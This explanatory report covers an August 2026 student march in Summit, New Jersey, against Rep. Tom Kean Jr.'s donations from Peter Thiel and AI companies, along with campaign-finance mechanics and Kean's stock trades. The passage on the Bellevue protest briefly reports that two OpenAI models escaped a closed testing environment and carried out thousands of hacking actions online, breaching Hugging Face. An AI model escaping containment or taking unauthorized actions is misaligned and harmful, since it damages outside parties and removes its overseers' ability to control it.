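# The August 2026 student march in Summit, New Jersey, against AI company money in politics

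## What happened in Summit on August 13, 2026?

On August 13, 2026, high school students and other young people marched through downtown Summit, New Jersey, to protest politicians taking money from artificial intelligence (AI) companies and the people behind them. They targeted Rep. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican who at the time represented New Jersey's 7th Congressional District (NJ-7), a swing district that includes Summit. They wanted Kean to stop taking money from AI companies and to return $7,000 from Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of Palantir. Palantir is a US company that sells governments and businesses software for combining and analyzing data. Its customers include US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. The march was part of a national week of protests called Dump Big Tech. Kean was seeking a third term in the midterm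 elections on November 3, less than three months later.

### The march and the rally

The fullest account of the day is *Palantir Tracks, ICE Attacks*, a press release that the organizers wrote and Insider NJ, a New Jersey politics website, published. Its crowd figure of more than 100 is therefore the organizers' own. *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, a September opinion piece in In These Times, gives the date and a turnout of "scores". A high school student who marched wrote it with an activist from Michigan, so both accounts come from people on the marchers' side. No local newspaper report or reply from Kean has come to light. The crowd figure is modest enough to take on trust, but the organizers' claims about Kean need more checking.

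The march, called "People Over Palantir", went through downtown Summit and included a rally outside the Beacon Unitarian Universalist Congregation, a church in the town. The organizers did not list the streets or make clear whether the rally came before or after the walk. Two of the handmade banners read "Palantir Tracks, ICE Attacks" and "Rep Tom Kean: Dump AI and Big Tech". The first was about Palantir's work for ICE, an immigration agency, and the second was about Kean's donors, with Thiel's $7,000 connecting the two complaints.

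Students spoke about Palantir's business with ICE, and about data centers, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. The most complete version of the argument came from Andreina, a youth member of one of the organizing groups, whom the organizers identified by first name only. In Andreina's account New Jersey families pay for Big Tech three times over: through the tax credits that data centers receive, through higher electric bills, and again when ICE uses their private data to separate parents from children. Liam Phelan, a youth organizer with another of the groups, accused Kean of taking donations from massive corporations while AI damaged the livelihoods of ordinary New Jerseyans. (Press releases often carry prepared statements, so these may not be quite the words the crowd heard.)

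Adults spoke too. Sunni Vargas, political director of the New Jersey Working Families Party, told officials who would not fight AI and its data centers to "step aside now". The Rev. Robin Tanner and Greg Vartan, a former Summit councilman who heads the town's Democratic organization, also joined the rally. Vartan argued that the issue should unite voters of every political leaning because nobody wants a data center in their backyard.

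The groups also pledged to reach more than 100,000 voters in NJ-7 before November and tell them about Kean's record on Big Tech. Election Day was 82 days after the march, so the pledge came to roughly 1,200 voters a day. The organizers wrote "reach" in one place and "talk to" in another. Talking to that many voters would be harder, because a text message can reach someone without a conversation.

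### Who organized it

Members of three groups organized the march. One of them, Make the Road Action New Jersey, organizes Latine and working-class residents around immigrant rights, workers' rights, affordable housing and climate policy. Its strongest bases include the majority-Latine cities of Elizabeth, Passaic and Perth Amboy, according to its *New Jersey* page. Its sister organization, Make the Road New Jersey, is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that runs community centers in the same three cities, offering legal, health and educational services. A staff biography at Rutgers University describes Make the Road Action as the "c4", a reference to section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which covers nonprofits that may lobby without limit and do some election work. Charities may not campaign for or against candidates, which is probably why the sister charity is not named as an organizer of a march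 aimed at a congressman seeking reelection.

The New Jersey Working Families Party describes itself on its *New Jersey* page as a grassroots independent political organization that elects candidates who share its values and campaigns for progressive policies. In some states, a minor party like this can nominate a major party's candidate on its own ballot line, a practice called fusion voting. The ACLU of New Jersey, which wants the practice restored, explains that New Jersey bans it. The party's influence in the state therefore comes largely from endorsements, including in Democratic primaries.

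Climate Revolution Action Network (CRAN) is a climate group that works with young people. Phelan spoke for it.

A progressive party and the president of the local Democrats were campaigning against a vulnerable Republican twelve weeks before an election, and a skeptical reader might suspect that AI money was just a convenient line of attack. There is some evidence against that, at least for Make the Road, which was evidently willing to press a Democrat on the same issue. The Jersey Vindicator reported that Make the Road had planned a protest for March 2 against Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a centrist Democrat, over $13,600 in Palantir-linked donations, the most that anyone in the state's congressional delegation had received.

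### Tom Kean Jr.

Kean, then 57, was in his second term. His father was a two-term governor of New Jersey, his grandfather a congressman and his great-grandfather a senator, as Catalini and Cappelletti reported in *Tom Kean discloses depression diagnosis behind 4-month absence from Congress* (2026). Despite his family's name, the seat was not safe. Tom Malinowski, a Democrat, won it from a Republican in 2018 and lost it to Kean in 2022. The district contains President Donald Trump's golf club at Bedminster, and Trump had endorsed Kean for a third term.

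Kean did not vote in the House between March 5 and June 30, 2026. He missed more than 140 votes, according to Roll Call's *Tom Kean returns to DC after months away and 140 missed votes* (2026). His office cited only a personal health matter. During his absence he introduced bills, submitted speeches for the record and won an uncontested primary on June 2. Reporters looking for him knocked on the doors of family properties. When he returned, he told the House that he had been in treatment for depression. He said he had gone into the hospital for tests and had not expected a long stay, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tom Kean reveals prolonged absence from Congress was because of depression*.

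Kean remained hard to find afterwards. In mid-July his aides were refusing to release a campaign schedule, and he walked past reporters without answering, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tom Kean is back in Congress but still isn’t talking* (2026), a story that first ran in The New York Times. Even the Republican chair of Sussex County, which the party regarded as crucial to his victory, was still waiting for dates. Kean had held no in-person town halls in two terms. His spokesman, Harrison Neely, said that the campaign was going "full speed ahead", that Kean's social media was active, and that he had never shared his schedule in earlier campaigns either.

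The organizers did not mention the illness or the absence in their release. Kean's habit of avoiding open meetings is still relevant to the march, because it left constituents few chances to ask him in public about his donors. The August recess, when members of Congress are normally at home, was an obvious time to march instead.

His opponent was Rebecca Bennett, a Democrat and former Navy helicopter pilot. At the end of June, the forecaster Inside Elections gave Bennett a slight edge, even though registered Republicans in the district outnumbered Democrats by about 19,000.

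### What "taking money" can mean

The demand was that Kean stop taking money from AI companies, but a candidate controls only some of the channels that US election law provides for political money.

A direct contribution goes to the candidate's own campaign, and the law limits its size. A company cannot contribute its own funds to a federal candidate, but it can run a political action committee (PAC), which collects donations from the company's staff and shareholders and gives limited amounts to candidates. Executives and investors can also give as individuals. The $7,000 was an individual contribution from Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, not from the company. A super PAC may raise unlimited sums from companies and people and spend them on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

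Kean could have refused checks from company PACs and refunded Thiel the next morning at very little cost. His campaign had $3.6 million on hand in mid-July, compared with $1.4 million for Bennett, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and $7,000 is about 0.2% of Kean's total. The demand made sense as a test of where he stood, but meeting it would hardly have weakened him.

The organizers wrote that AI companies had raised more than $200 million for the midterms. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reported that a single pro-AI super PAC, Leading the Future, was projected to spend $200 million. Kean could not return these larger sums because they would never have passed through his campaign. He could at most have denounced them. A politician might therefore meet both of the Summit demands and still benefit from AI companies' spending on the election.

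### The claims behind the demands

The marchers supported their demands with a string of factual claims, which went well beyond Kean's campaign account. As the organizers put them:

- Kean had taken donations from AI companies, as well as the $7,000 from Thiel.
- As a sitting congressman he had made money for himself by trading AI stocks, in deals worth over $90,000.
- Palantir makes billions of dollars from providing private data to ICE.
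- The data centers behind AI from companies such as Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI push up the cost of electricity, use up drinking water and pollute neighborhoods. New Jersey families pay for them through tax credits as well as through their bills.
- AI companies had already raised more than $200 million to spend on the midterms.
- AI companies give to Kean because they know he will "look the other way".

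Campaign filings, stock disclosures, federal contracts and utility data are relevant to most of these claims. Vargas's charge that Kean would look the other way is different because it concerns the donors' and Kean's motives, so no filing can prove or disprove it. Kean's votes and public positions on AI are the closest available evidence.

### The Dump Big Tech week

The Summit groups were responding to a national call from Make the Road, the environmental group Food & Water Watch, and People's Action Institute, a network of local activist groups with a campaign on utility bills called United Ratepayers. In its message to supporters that week, People's Action also named the Athena Coalition as a partner. The common demand was that elected officials "dump Big Tech". People's Action had listed reasons in an earlier message: utility rates, wildfires and floods, election spending, lost jobs,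 the undermining of teachers, harm to children and government tracking. Local groups could more or less choose which of these to emphasize.

Some of the week's protests were against technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Palantir, according to Tech Brew's *Protests outside NYC offices of Palantir, Google denounce data centers*. Others targeted politicians in five states (California, Nevada, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania) or places in West Virginia and Oregon where data centers were being built.

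On Monday, August 10, more than 30 student activists held a sit-in in Washington over jobs and political power. They occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's new lobbying office, a few blocks from the White House, with a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and signs reading "OpenAI Bought My Senator". The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, organized the sit-in with QuitGPT, a group that opposes AI. Police arrested 13 people after about two hours, according to Sunrise. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) cited a Metropolitan Police incident report that also lists 13 arrests, for unlawful entry. Raya Gupta, a student organizer who was there, spoke of a generation with no guarantee of work after college, clean drinking water or any say in politics.

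Two days later, a protest outside Palantir's unmarked office in New York focused on ICE. The student and the activist who wrote for In These Times put the crowd at more than 300. Speakers said they feared ICE was using Palantir's technology to watch immigrant communities. Most of the protesters covered their faces, some with paper masks of cartoon characters and superheroes, because they thought the company might use facial recognition on them. One youth organizer from Make the Road gave only a first name, as Andreina did in Summit the next day.

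Earlier the same day, protesters at a separate demonstration outside Google's offices, a few blocks away, objected to the water and energy that Google's data centers consume. One of them, Zack Winestine, also told Tech Brew that Google was forcing AI on people who only wanted to use its search engine. The demonstration had little to do with immigration.

Protests elsewhere were often against one particular building. In Buffalo on August 11, members of the local group PUSH Buffalo rallied against a planned 2.2-million-square-foot data center in rural Genesee County, whose developers had asked for $1.46 billion in state and local tax breaks. According to People's Action, a member of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, which had sued to stop construction, warned the rally about noise, heat and light next to the nation's territory. In Ypsilanti, Michigan, on August 8, more than 100 people protested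 against a computing center that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory plan to build there. The center will be used for nuclear weapons research. Ten days after the protest, the township's trustees voted for a six-month moratorium on large electrical expansions.

The protest in Bellevue, Washington, on Friday, August 14, was the least like the one in Summit. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped a closed testing environment and carried out some 17,600 hacking actions on the open internet over four days, breaching Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents, in hot pink vests, danced into the lobby of OpenAI's building singing "Happy Rogue Day", according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. They were also concerned about data centers and energy, but their joke was about companies losing control of their own systems. The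 Summit organizers did not raise that concern in their release.

The protest most like Summit's was in Hazleton, Pennsylvania. On August 12, dozens of people gathered outside the office of Rep. Rob Bresnahan, another Republican, and called on him to oppose new data centers and refuse contributions from Big Tech billionaires, including Thiel. The Summit marchers combined that demand with the complaint about ICE from New York and the one about electric bills from Buffalo, so their list of claims was broad.

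The organizers in Summit counted dozens of rallies in more than 20 states. The In These Times piece reports more than 40 actions over the month, with more than a thousand participants. Those totals imply that most of the actions were small. The protests at Palantir's office, in Ypsilanti, in Summit and in Washington drew at least 530 people in total. If the national total was not far above a thousand, the remaining actions averaged about a dozen people each, and Summit's march was among the largest of the week. This estimate is rough because all of the counts are minimums and most come from participants.

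Attendance at one week's rallies is a poor measure of how many people share the complaint. Vartan's remark about voters across the political spectrum has some support from outside the campaign. In July, conservative organizers had led a round of protests against data centers with many more events, including 18 in Texas alone, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*. They asked for openness about new projects, protection of local resources, well-paid union jobs and a way to hold developers to their promises. Some opposed moratoriums like the one New York had adopted.

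## What did Kean take from Peter Thiel and AI companies?

The marchers said that Kean had taken $7,000 from Thiel and donations from AI companies. Both claims appear to be true, though the AI company donations were quite small. The $7,000 was the most that Thiel could legally give Kean's campaign for 2026. It probably reached Kean as part of a much larger check that Thiel wrote to a fund for House Republicans. Companies that develop AI gave at least $4,000 of the more than $6 million that Kean raised.

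### Why the sum was $7,000

In the 2025–26 election cycle, one person could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, or $7,000 in total. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the limits and publishes campaigns' reports of money received and spent, adjusts the limit for inflation every two years. It was $3,300 per election in the previous cycle. A candidate may collect the primary half even without a primary opponent. Kean had none in June 2026, so his campaign could save most of that money for the autumn.

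Kean's reports fit the rule. Kean for Congress' *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025), which covers April through June, lists many donors with an entry of exactly $3,500 and a running total of exactly $7,000, including the casino developer Steve Wynn, the broker Charles Schwab and the racing-team owner Roger Penske. $7,000 was an ordinary gift to Kean from a rich Republican donor, so it is weak evidence that Thiel took a special interest in him.

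### How one check reaches dozens of campaigns

In February 2025 Thiel gave $852,200 to Grow the Majority. This is a joint fundraising committee, which takes one large check and divides it among many campaigns and party groups, within the legal limit for each. House Speaker Mike Johnson formed it after becoming speaker in 2023. According to Moore's *Fossil Fuel and Finance Donors Pour Millions Into House GOP War Chest* (2025), the participants include:

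- Johnson's own campaign
- the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), the House Republicans' campaign organization
- the Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports House Republicans
- the campaigns of numerous members in competitive seats.

Grow the Majority raised more than $24.1 million in the first three months of 2025, mostly from two dozen big donors. The oil executive Tim Dunn and the retired investor Rex Sinquefield each gave $1.1 million, more than Thiel.

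Such a committee works roughly like this:

1. The participants sign an agreement with a formula for dividing the money.
2. A donor writes one check, which can be as large as all the participants' separate limits added together.
3. The committee applies the formula. If a share would put the donor over the limit for one participant, perhaps because the donor has already given to that campaign directly, the committee moves the excess to others.
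4. It deducts its fundraising costs and sends each participant a lump sum made up of many donors' shares.
5. The participant reports the lump sum to the FEC and lists the donors behind it, so that anyone can check each donor's total against the limit.

One clear example appears in the Congressional Record (2025), which lists the political donations that Charles Kushner, a real estate developer, had to disclose to the Senate after Trump nominated him as an ambassador. They included $50,000 to Grow the Majority on August 19, 2024. Under the same date he listed $41,300 to the NRCC, $5,000 in two parts to Johnson's American Revival PAC, $3,300 to Johnson's campaign and $400 to the Congressional Leadership Fund, which add up to exactly $50,000. The first three sums were the most that the law then allowed a donor to give to a party committee in a year, a PAC in a year and a candidate in one election.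 Grow the Majority seems to have given those three recipients the legal maximum and sent the remaining $400 to the Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC that can accept unlimited donations.

Kushner's $50,000 ran out before any of it reached members in competitive seats. Thiel's check was 17 times as large, and nearly 30 Republican campaigns received a share. If each got the full $7,000, together they received about $210,000, a quarter of the check. That would leave about $640,000 for party committees, PACs and the committee's own costs.

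### Did Kean's $7,000 come that way?

Thiel's money probably reached Kean through Grow the Majority, but the filings do not quite settle the question. Kean was certainly one of the beneficiaries of Grow the Majority. Kean for Congress reported receiving $107,072.92 from it on June 30, 2025, and $313,337.43 for the cycle so far, so $206,264.51 had arrived earlier.

The campaign listed 52 donors behind the June 30 transfer, and Thiel is not among them. His share is more likely to be in the earlier $206,264.51, because he wrote his check in February. Kean raised $970,532 between January and March 2025, more than in the first quarter of any of his earlier campaigns, according to *Kean raises massive $971k to kick off 2026 re-election campaign* (Fox, 2025). Comparing that figure with the totals in the next report shows that his campaign took in only about $34,000 in the last weeks of 2024. Most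 of the $206,264.51 must therefore have come in 2025, which fits the date of Thiel's check. The $206,264.51 was also large enough to include 29 gifts of $7,000.

Thiel's gift may not have reached Kean through Grow the Majority. Sinquefield, who gave that committee $1.1 million in March, has a $3,500 entry on June 30 and a cycle total of $7,000, so his money seems to have reached Kean in two halves. Thiel has no June entry, so if his gift came through the same committee, both halves must have come in a different transfer. Donors could also reach the maximum by more than one route. Wynn's two halves arrived four days apart in separate transfers, and another joint committee, Defend Our Majority, had sent Kean $162,995.23 by late June. The names in Kean's report for January through March 2025 would confirm the route.

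Thiel may never have chosen Kean as a recipient. Donors to Grow the Majority give to support a Republican majority, and their money is divided among campaigns by formula. That weakens any suggestion that Thiel was trying to buy influence with Kean in particular, but it has little bearing on the marchers' demand, because Kean's campaign accepted the money and could have returned it however it arrived.

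### Thiel's money and Palantir's

"Palantir money" in a candidate's account can only come from the company's PAC or from people connected with the company. Palantir reported in a disclosure to Congress that its PAC gave $1,000 to Rep. Pete Aguilar, a California Democrat, in September 2025.

Purge Palantir, a campaign that presses politicians to give such money back, counts gifts from the PAC and from anyone who named Palantir as their employer in FEC records. Its *The Palantir Payroll* explains that the totals leave out gifts from some board members who reported working for other companies, such as Thiel. The campaign lists him separately, under "The Apex Donor". By this method, Kean's Palantir total does not include the $7,000.

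Thiel's donations should be distinguished from the company's money. He co-founded the company, sits on its board and gains when it does well, but he has many other interests, and nobody can tell from a filing which of them a donation was meant to serve. He sat out the 2024 election cycle and then, in February 2026, gave $1.5 million to Club for Growth Action, the super PAC of a group that opposes high taxes and government regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Billionaires Thiel and Uihlein Pump Millions Into Republican PAC* (2026). That gift was more than 200 times what Kean received.

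At least in their main demand, the organizers asked Kean to return a donation from Thiel, whom they called "the billionaire behind Palantir", and did not say that the company had given it. It is inaccurate to say that "Kean took $7,000 from Palantir".

Palantir's executives give to both parties. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks corporate political money, lists several candidates who each received $7,000 from them, including two Republicans, Rep. John Rutherford and Sen. Todd Young, and a Democrat, Rep. Josh Riley.

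### Kean's other technology donors

Whether Kean took donations from AI companies depends on what counts as an AI company, and the organizers did not name the donors they meant. The table shows notable technology-related gifts from Kean's 2025 filings and from *Corporate PACs Kept Donating to Tom Kean Jr. During Capitol Hill Absence*, by the Washington news site NOTUS. NOTUS described the company PACs' gifts only as "four-figure contributions", so each was between $1,000 and $9,999. Other filings may list more such gifts.

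| Donor | Amount | When | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's PAC | $2,000 | June 2025 | AI developer |
| Amazon's PAC | $1,000 | June 2025 | AI developer, also a supplier of computing |
| SpaceX's PAC | Four figures | Spring 2026 | Rockets and satellites; AI developer since taking over xAI in February 2026 |
| Constellation Energy's PAC | Four figures | Spring 2026 | Supplier of electricity |
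| Entergy's PAC | Four figures | Spring 2026 | Supplier of electricity |
| Palmer Luckey, founder of Anduril | More than $900 | March 2026 | Weapons that use AI |
| Peter Thiel | $7,000 | Probably early 2025 | Investor, co-founder of Palantir |
| Keith Rabois | $7,000 | By June 2025 | Investor |
| Fred Voccola | $7,000 | By September 2025 | Software for companies' IT departments |
| Coinbase's PAC | Four figures | Spring 2026 | Cryptocurrency exchange |
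| Comcast's PAC | Four figures | Spring 2026 | Cable and internet |

Only Google, Amazon and SpaceX clearly fit the phrase "AI companies". Together their PACs gave between $4,000 and about $13,000. The claim is therefore true, but these gifts are small for a House race. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, the three companies the organizers named in their complaints about data centers, are not among these donors.

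A looser definition would include Anduril, a defense contractor that builds autonomous weapons. It might also include investors such as Rabois, whom Kean's campaign listed as a partner at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Thiel co-founded and an early backer of Palantir, SpaceX and Anduril. Rabois's second $3,500 reached Kean through Grow the Majority on June 30, probably by the same route as Thiel's money. Several of the gifts in the table thus come from one circle of investors and founders, which lends some support to the marchers' focus on Thiel.

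Constellation and Entergy are harder to classify. They sell power to all sorts of customers, and neither is really an AI company. But both have large contracts tied to data centers, including Meta's, and stand to gain from the growth in electricity demand that the marchers were protesting. Coinbase, Comcast and Voccola's firm, Kaseya, are technology donors but not AI companies in any useful sense.

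The organizers did not mention a gift from George Zoley, which has a more direct connection to ICE than Thiel's. Zoley is the executive chairman of the GEO Group, a private prison company that runs detention centers for ICE, including Delaney Hall in Newark. He was among the donors behind the June 30 transfer, with $1,506.90. His gift would have been an obvious example for a march that was partly about deportations.

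### Why companies gave to an absent congressman

The company PACs that NOTUS listed donated to Kean while he was away from Congress and not voting, so it is hard to see their donations as payment for anything he was doing at the time. NOTUS points instead to his seats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and on its subcommittees for communications and technology and for commerce, manufacturing and trade. Companies with business before those panels have a reason to stay on good terms with their members, even when those members are absent. Kean's campaign did not immediately respond to NOTUS's request for comment.

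NOTUS also wrote that corporate interests were "flooding" Kean's account with cash, which is too strong. By its own figures, he raised just under $300,000 from April through June 2026. He had raised $931,677 in the same quarter of 2025. Kean for Congress' *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for April 1 to May 13 shows $65,000 from PACs of all kinds and $84,226 from individuals. Per day, PACs gave about 30% less than in the spring of 2025, and individuals gave less than half as much. The comparison is rough because donations tend to cluster at the end of a quarter and the 2026 report stops mid-quarter.

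### How much the money mattered to Kean

Kean raised $6.1 million through October 14, 2026. Thiel's $7,000 was about 0.1% of that. Even if every PAC in the table gave $9,999, the largest four-figure amount, all the gifts listed there would total about $75,000, or 1.2%.

Joint fundraising mattered much more to Kean than any single technology donor. By May 13, 2026, he had raised $4.6 million, of which $1.5 million, about a third, came from joint committees. PACs of all kinds had given another $1.1 million, about a quarter. Kean would have lost a lot of money if he had refused his share of the large checks that billionaires write to committees like Grow the Majority, but the marchers did not ask him to do that.

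Legal limits keep nearly every direct gift small next to a campaign's total, and even a small donation can buy some goodwill. But this money was such a low percentage of Kean's total that it is implausible that he depended on it or would have changed his position on AI to keep it.

### Bennett and the corporate PAC pledge

Rebecca Bennett, Kean's Democratic opponent, refused money from corporate PACs. In October 2026 NJTODAY.NEWS, a local news site, examined the terms of that pledge and reported that she had still taken donations from executives and investors. Such a pledge covers only the committees that companies run, so a candidate can still accept money from a company's employees, shareholders or founders.

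Under Bennett's rule, Kean would have had to turn down money from the Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Constellation and other company PACs. He could have kept the money from Rabois and Luckey, as well as the $7,000 from Thiel, the gift the marchers objected to most.

The pledge would have cost Kean more in donations than it cost Bennett. Company PACs generally prefer sitting members, especially those on committees that matter to their business, so a challenger who refuses their money usually gives up little. The pledge was still a real difference between the two candidates, and it matched part of what the marchers demanded. They addressed only Kean and did not mention Bennett's donors.

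### Did Kean give the money back?

No refund to Thiel has come to light. By mid-May 2026, Kean's campaign had refunded $35,246.71 to individual donors over the cycle, about five times Thiel's gift. Campaigns often give refunds because a donor has gone over the limit, which happens easily when money arrives through several joint committees at once.

The totals alone do not rule out an early, unannounced refund. Kean for Congress' amended *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for July through September 2025 shows refunds of $16,259.14, enough to include $7,000. The campaign said it would amend that report again to show a difference of $18,099.63, which it blamed on a software problem. Refunds in the six weeks to May 13, 2026, came to $2,359.05, too little to include the full $7,000. It also seems unlikely that three organizations would march to demand a refund that Kean had already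 made.

If Kean refunded the money after the march, the refund should appear in one of three reports: the quarterly report for July through September, the pre-election report, which runs to October 14, or the post-election report, which runs to November 23 and was due on December 3. It is unclear whether any of them lists a refund.

A full refund of $7,000 would have left the other $845,200 of Thiel's donation in place. Kean's campaign was only one recipient of the $41.2 million that Grow the Majority paid out between January and September 2025, according to its FEC report (Grow the Majority, 2025). If any of Thiel's remaining money went to the NRCC, it could still have paid for advertising in Kean's district.

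## Did Kean profit from AI stocks?

Kean almost certainly made money from companies that benefit from AI. The organizers wrote that he had "personally profited from trading more than $90,000 worth of AI stocks", but $90,000 is the most that a family partnership, of which Kean owns a third, could have spent on shares in three suppliers to data centers. He probably gained more from Microsoft and Oracle, which the organizers did not mention. No evidence has emerged that he chose any of the trades himself.

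### The three companies

The figure probably came from Hayes's *NJ Rep. Kean profited from AI stocks as data center backlash grew* (2026), which the New York news site Gothamist published two weeks before the march. Hayes reported that Kean had bought "at least $90,000" of shares in Texas Instruments, nVent and Analog Devices, and had "reaped up to $30,000" by selling some of them in April 2026.

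Texas Instruments and Analog Devices make chips that help manage a data center's power supply, and nVent provides liquid cooling that keeps the processors from overheating. None of the three builds data centers or develops AI, and all three also sell to many customers outside the AI industry, so "AI stocks" is a loose name for them. The name has some basis, because the data center boom has helped push up their share prices. According to Hayes, Texas Instruments rose about 82% between November 2025 and July 2026, and nVent rose about 190% in the year or so before Kean's April sale.

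### What the $90,000 measures

Members of Congress disclose stock trades in periodic transaction reports, which give each trade's date and a range for its value. Kean's reports show nine trades in the three companies before the march, all made through the Kean Family Partnership and all in the lowest range on his forms, $1,001 to $15,000.

| Date | Company | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| December 13, 2024 | Analog Devices | Bought |
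| March 7, 2025 | nVent | Bought |
| April 1, 2025 | nVent | Bought |
| April 24, 2025 | Analog Devices | Bought |
| November 26, 2025 | Texas Instruments | Bought |
| April 14, 2026 | Texas Instruments | Bought |
| April 15, 2026 | nVent | Sold in part |
| April 29, 2026 | Analog Devices | Sold in part |
| June 30, 2026 | Analog Devices | Sold in part |

Kean reported the nVent purchases to the Clerk of the House of Representatives in a *Periodic Transaction Report* (2025) he signed in April 2025, and the first Texas Instruments purchase in another *Periodic Transaction Report* (2025) from that December. The 2026 trades are in the reports he signed in May and July. The two Analog Devices purchases appear in his annual reports to the Clerk for 2024 and 2025.

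Six purchases of $1,001 to $15,000 each add up to between $6,006 and $90,000, so Hayes should have written "at most", not "at least". The total was probably well above the minimum, since the partnership's nVent and Analog Devices shares were each worth at least $15,001 at the end of 2025. Hayes also wrote that the purchases dated from April 2025 onward, but only four did, and those cost at most $60,000 in total.

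Kean's annual report for 2025 lists the April 1 nVent purchase twice. The periodic report from the time lists it once, so the second entry is probably a duplicate. Counting both entries would raise the maximum to $105,000.

The organizers changed Hayes's "at least $90,000" of purchases to "more than $90,000" of trading. If sales count as trading, the nine trades were worth between $9,009 and $135,000, and the filings don't show whether the total passed $90,000.

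### How much Kean could have made

The organizers did not claim that Kean made a $90,000 profit, though a quick reader could easily think they did. The partnership received at most $30,000 for the shares it sold in April. That amount includes the money it originally paid for them, so the $30,000 was not a profit either.

The three sales before the march brought in between $3,003 and $45,000. If nVent shares had risen by 190%, about two-thirds of the proceeds from them would have been profit. Even if Analog Devices shares had risen as much, the total profit on the three sales would have been at most about $30,000. The partnership had not sold any of its Texas Instruments shares, so any gain on those was unrealized.

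Kean reports a 33% interest in the partnership, which he shares with his siblings. It is unclear whether the ranges on his forms cover the whole partnership's trades or only his share. If they cover the whole partnership, his part of the profit was at most about $10,000.

### Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet

Kean had much more money in companies that are clearly part of the AI boom. At the end of 2025, the accounts he reported held between $360,008 and $900,000 in Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to his annual report to the Clerk of the House of Representatives. This includes an Amazon holding of $15,001 to $50,000 that belonged to his wife.

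The same report gives ranges for the income from each holding, so it is better evidence of profit than the periodic reports. In 2025 Kean reported $5,001 to $15,000 in capital gains on Microsoft shares in an account at State Street, a bank. Oracle shares in that account brought in another $15,001 to $50,000 in capital gains and dividends, and the partnership's Oracle shares brought in $2,501 to $5,000. The total is between $22,503 and $70,000.

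These companies were in business long before the AI boom, and some of the gains may have built up over many years. But if nVent counts as an AI stock, it is hard to exclude Microsoft or Oracle. Kean signed this report on August 13, 2026, the day of the march, so the organizers could not have used it when planning their case. It is better evidence that he profited than the figure they chose.

### Trades during and after Kean's absence

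Trading continued while Kean was away from Congress. By May 22 he had certified 13 trades made since March 10, according to the Washington Examiner's *Thomas Kean Jr. signs off on stock trades despite monthslong House absence* (2026). He certified five more on June 18 and another 18 on July 15, although one June 1 purchase appears in both the June and July reports and may be a duplicate.

Hayes's *NJ Rep. Tom Kean reaped as much $340K in June stock trades* (2026) noted that six of the June trades took place on the day Kean won his primary. Another, a sale of Analog Devices shares, took place on June 30, the day he told the House about his depression. The headline is misleading. The 18 trades were worth between $46,018 and $340,000 in total, but six were purchases, including a US Treasury note. The 12 sales brought in between $26,012 and $215,000, and only part of that was profit.

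In September Kean disclosed purchases of up to $30,000 in Linde and MasTec, as Hayes reported in *NJ Rep. Kean acquired more data center stocks as backlash to AI* (2026). MasTec is a construction company that advertises "End to End Data Center Delivery". Linde mainly sells industrial gases. Hayes connected Linde to a data center proposed in Wayne County, Pennsylvania, but the developer there may be a different firm. The disclosure came a month after the march, so it could not have been part of the organizers' claim.

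### Kean's defense

Kean denied that he traded stocks. His spokesman, Harrison Neely, told Hayes that it was "misleading" to suggest he did. Neely said that Kean's assets were in a "blind structure" and that Kean had no input on the trades or prior knowledge of them. He added that Kean did not believe members of Congress should trade stocks. In September Kean told Hayes, "I do not direct, influence, approve or participate in a single investment decision." He said that independent financial professionals managed all his investable assets.

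Kean also accused Bennett of repeating claims about his finances that independent reporting had shown to be false, but he did not identify that reporting in the parts of his statement that Hayes quoted. He called himself Congress's leading advocate for stronger ethics rules and pointed to his July vote for the Stop Insider Trading Act. He had also introduced two bills, according to his office's *Kean Votes to Ban Members of Congress from Trading Stocks* (2026). One would bar members from financial transactions involving certain foreign adversaries, and the other from short-selling, or betting against, American companies.

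The trades are consistent with his account. They continued while he was in the hospital and ranged from Treasury notes to underwear makers and precious metals, which looks more like a managed portfolio than a bet on AI. The reports Kean signed in June, July and August 2026 include a comment that outside advisors make the trades without his input. His May report does not, so he seems to have added the comment after his trades became news. The claim about the advisors comes only from Kean and his staff, and no outside body has confirmed it.

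Even if the defense is entirely true, it answers only part of the marchers' complaint. "Personally profited" is fair, because an investor profits from the right shares whether he or a manager picks them. But "trading" suggests that Kean made the decisions, and there is no good evidence for that.

### A "blind structure" and a qualified blind trust

"Blind structure" is Kean's own term for his arrangement. The House Ethics Committee must approve a qualified blind trust, which is meant to keep a member from knowing which companies he has invested in, so that he cannot favor them in his work.

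Kean tried to set up a qualified blind trust soon after he took office in 2023, as Wildstein reported in *Kean stays out of decisions involving personal investments* (2025). His attorney, Steve Roberts, said that the committee would not let Kean tell the trustee to avoid companies tied to countries such as Russia, Iran and China, or bar the trustee from short-selling American companies. Kean insisted on both limits and did not get approval, so he gave the instructions to private managers instead. Roberts described the policy in a letter to the committee. The committee presumably forbids such instructions because they give the owner some control over the trust and some knowledge of what it holds.

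The difficulty Kean described was real. Rep. Rob Bresnahan, the Pennsylvania Republican whose office drew a Dump Big Tech protest, had similar trouble. A qualified blind trust would have required him to replace his advisers of about two decades with an independent trustee, and he said the process could take up to a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rob Bresnahan puts more guardrails on stock trades after scrutiny*.

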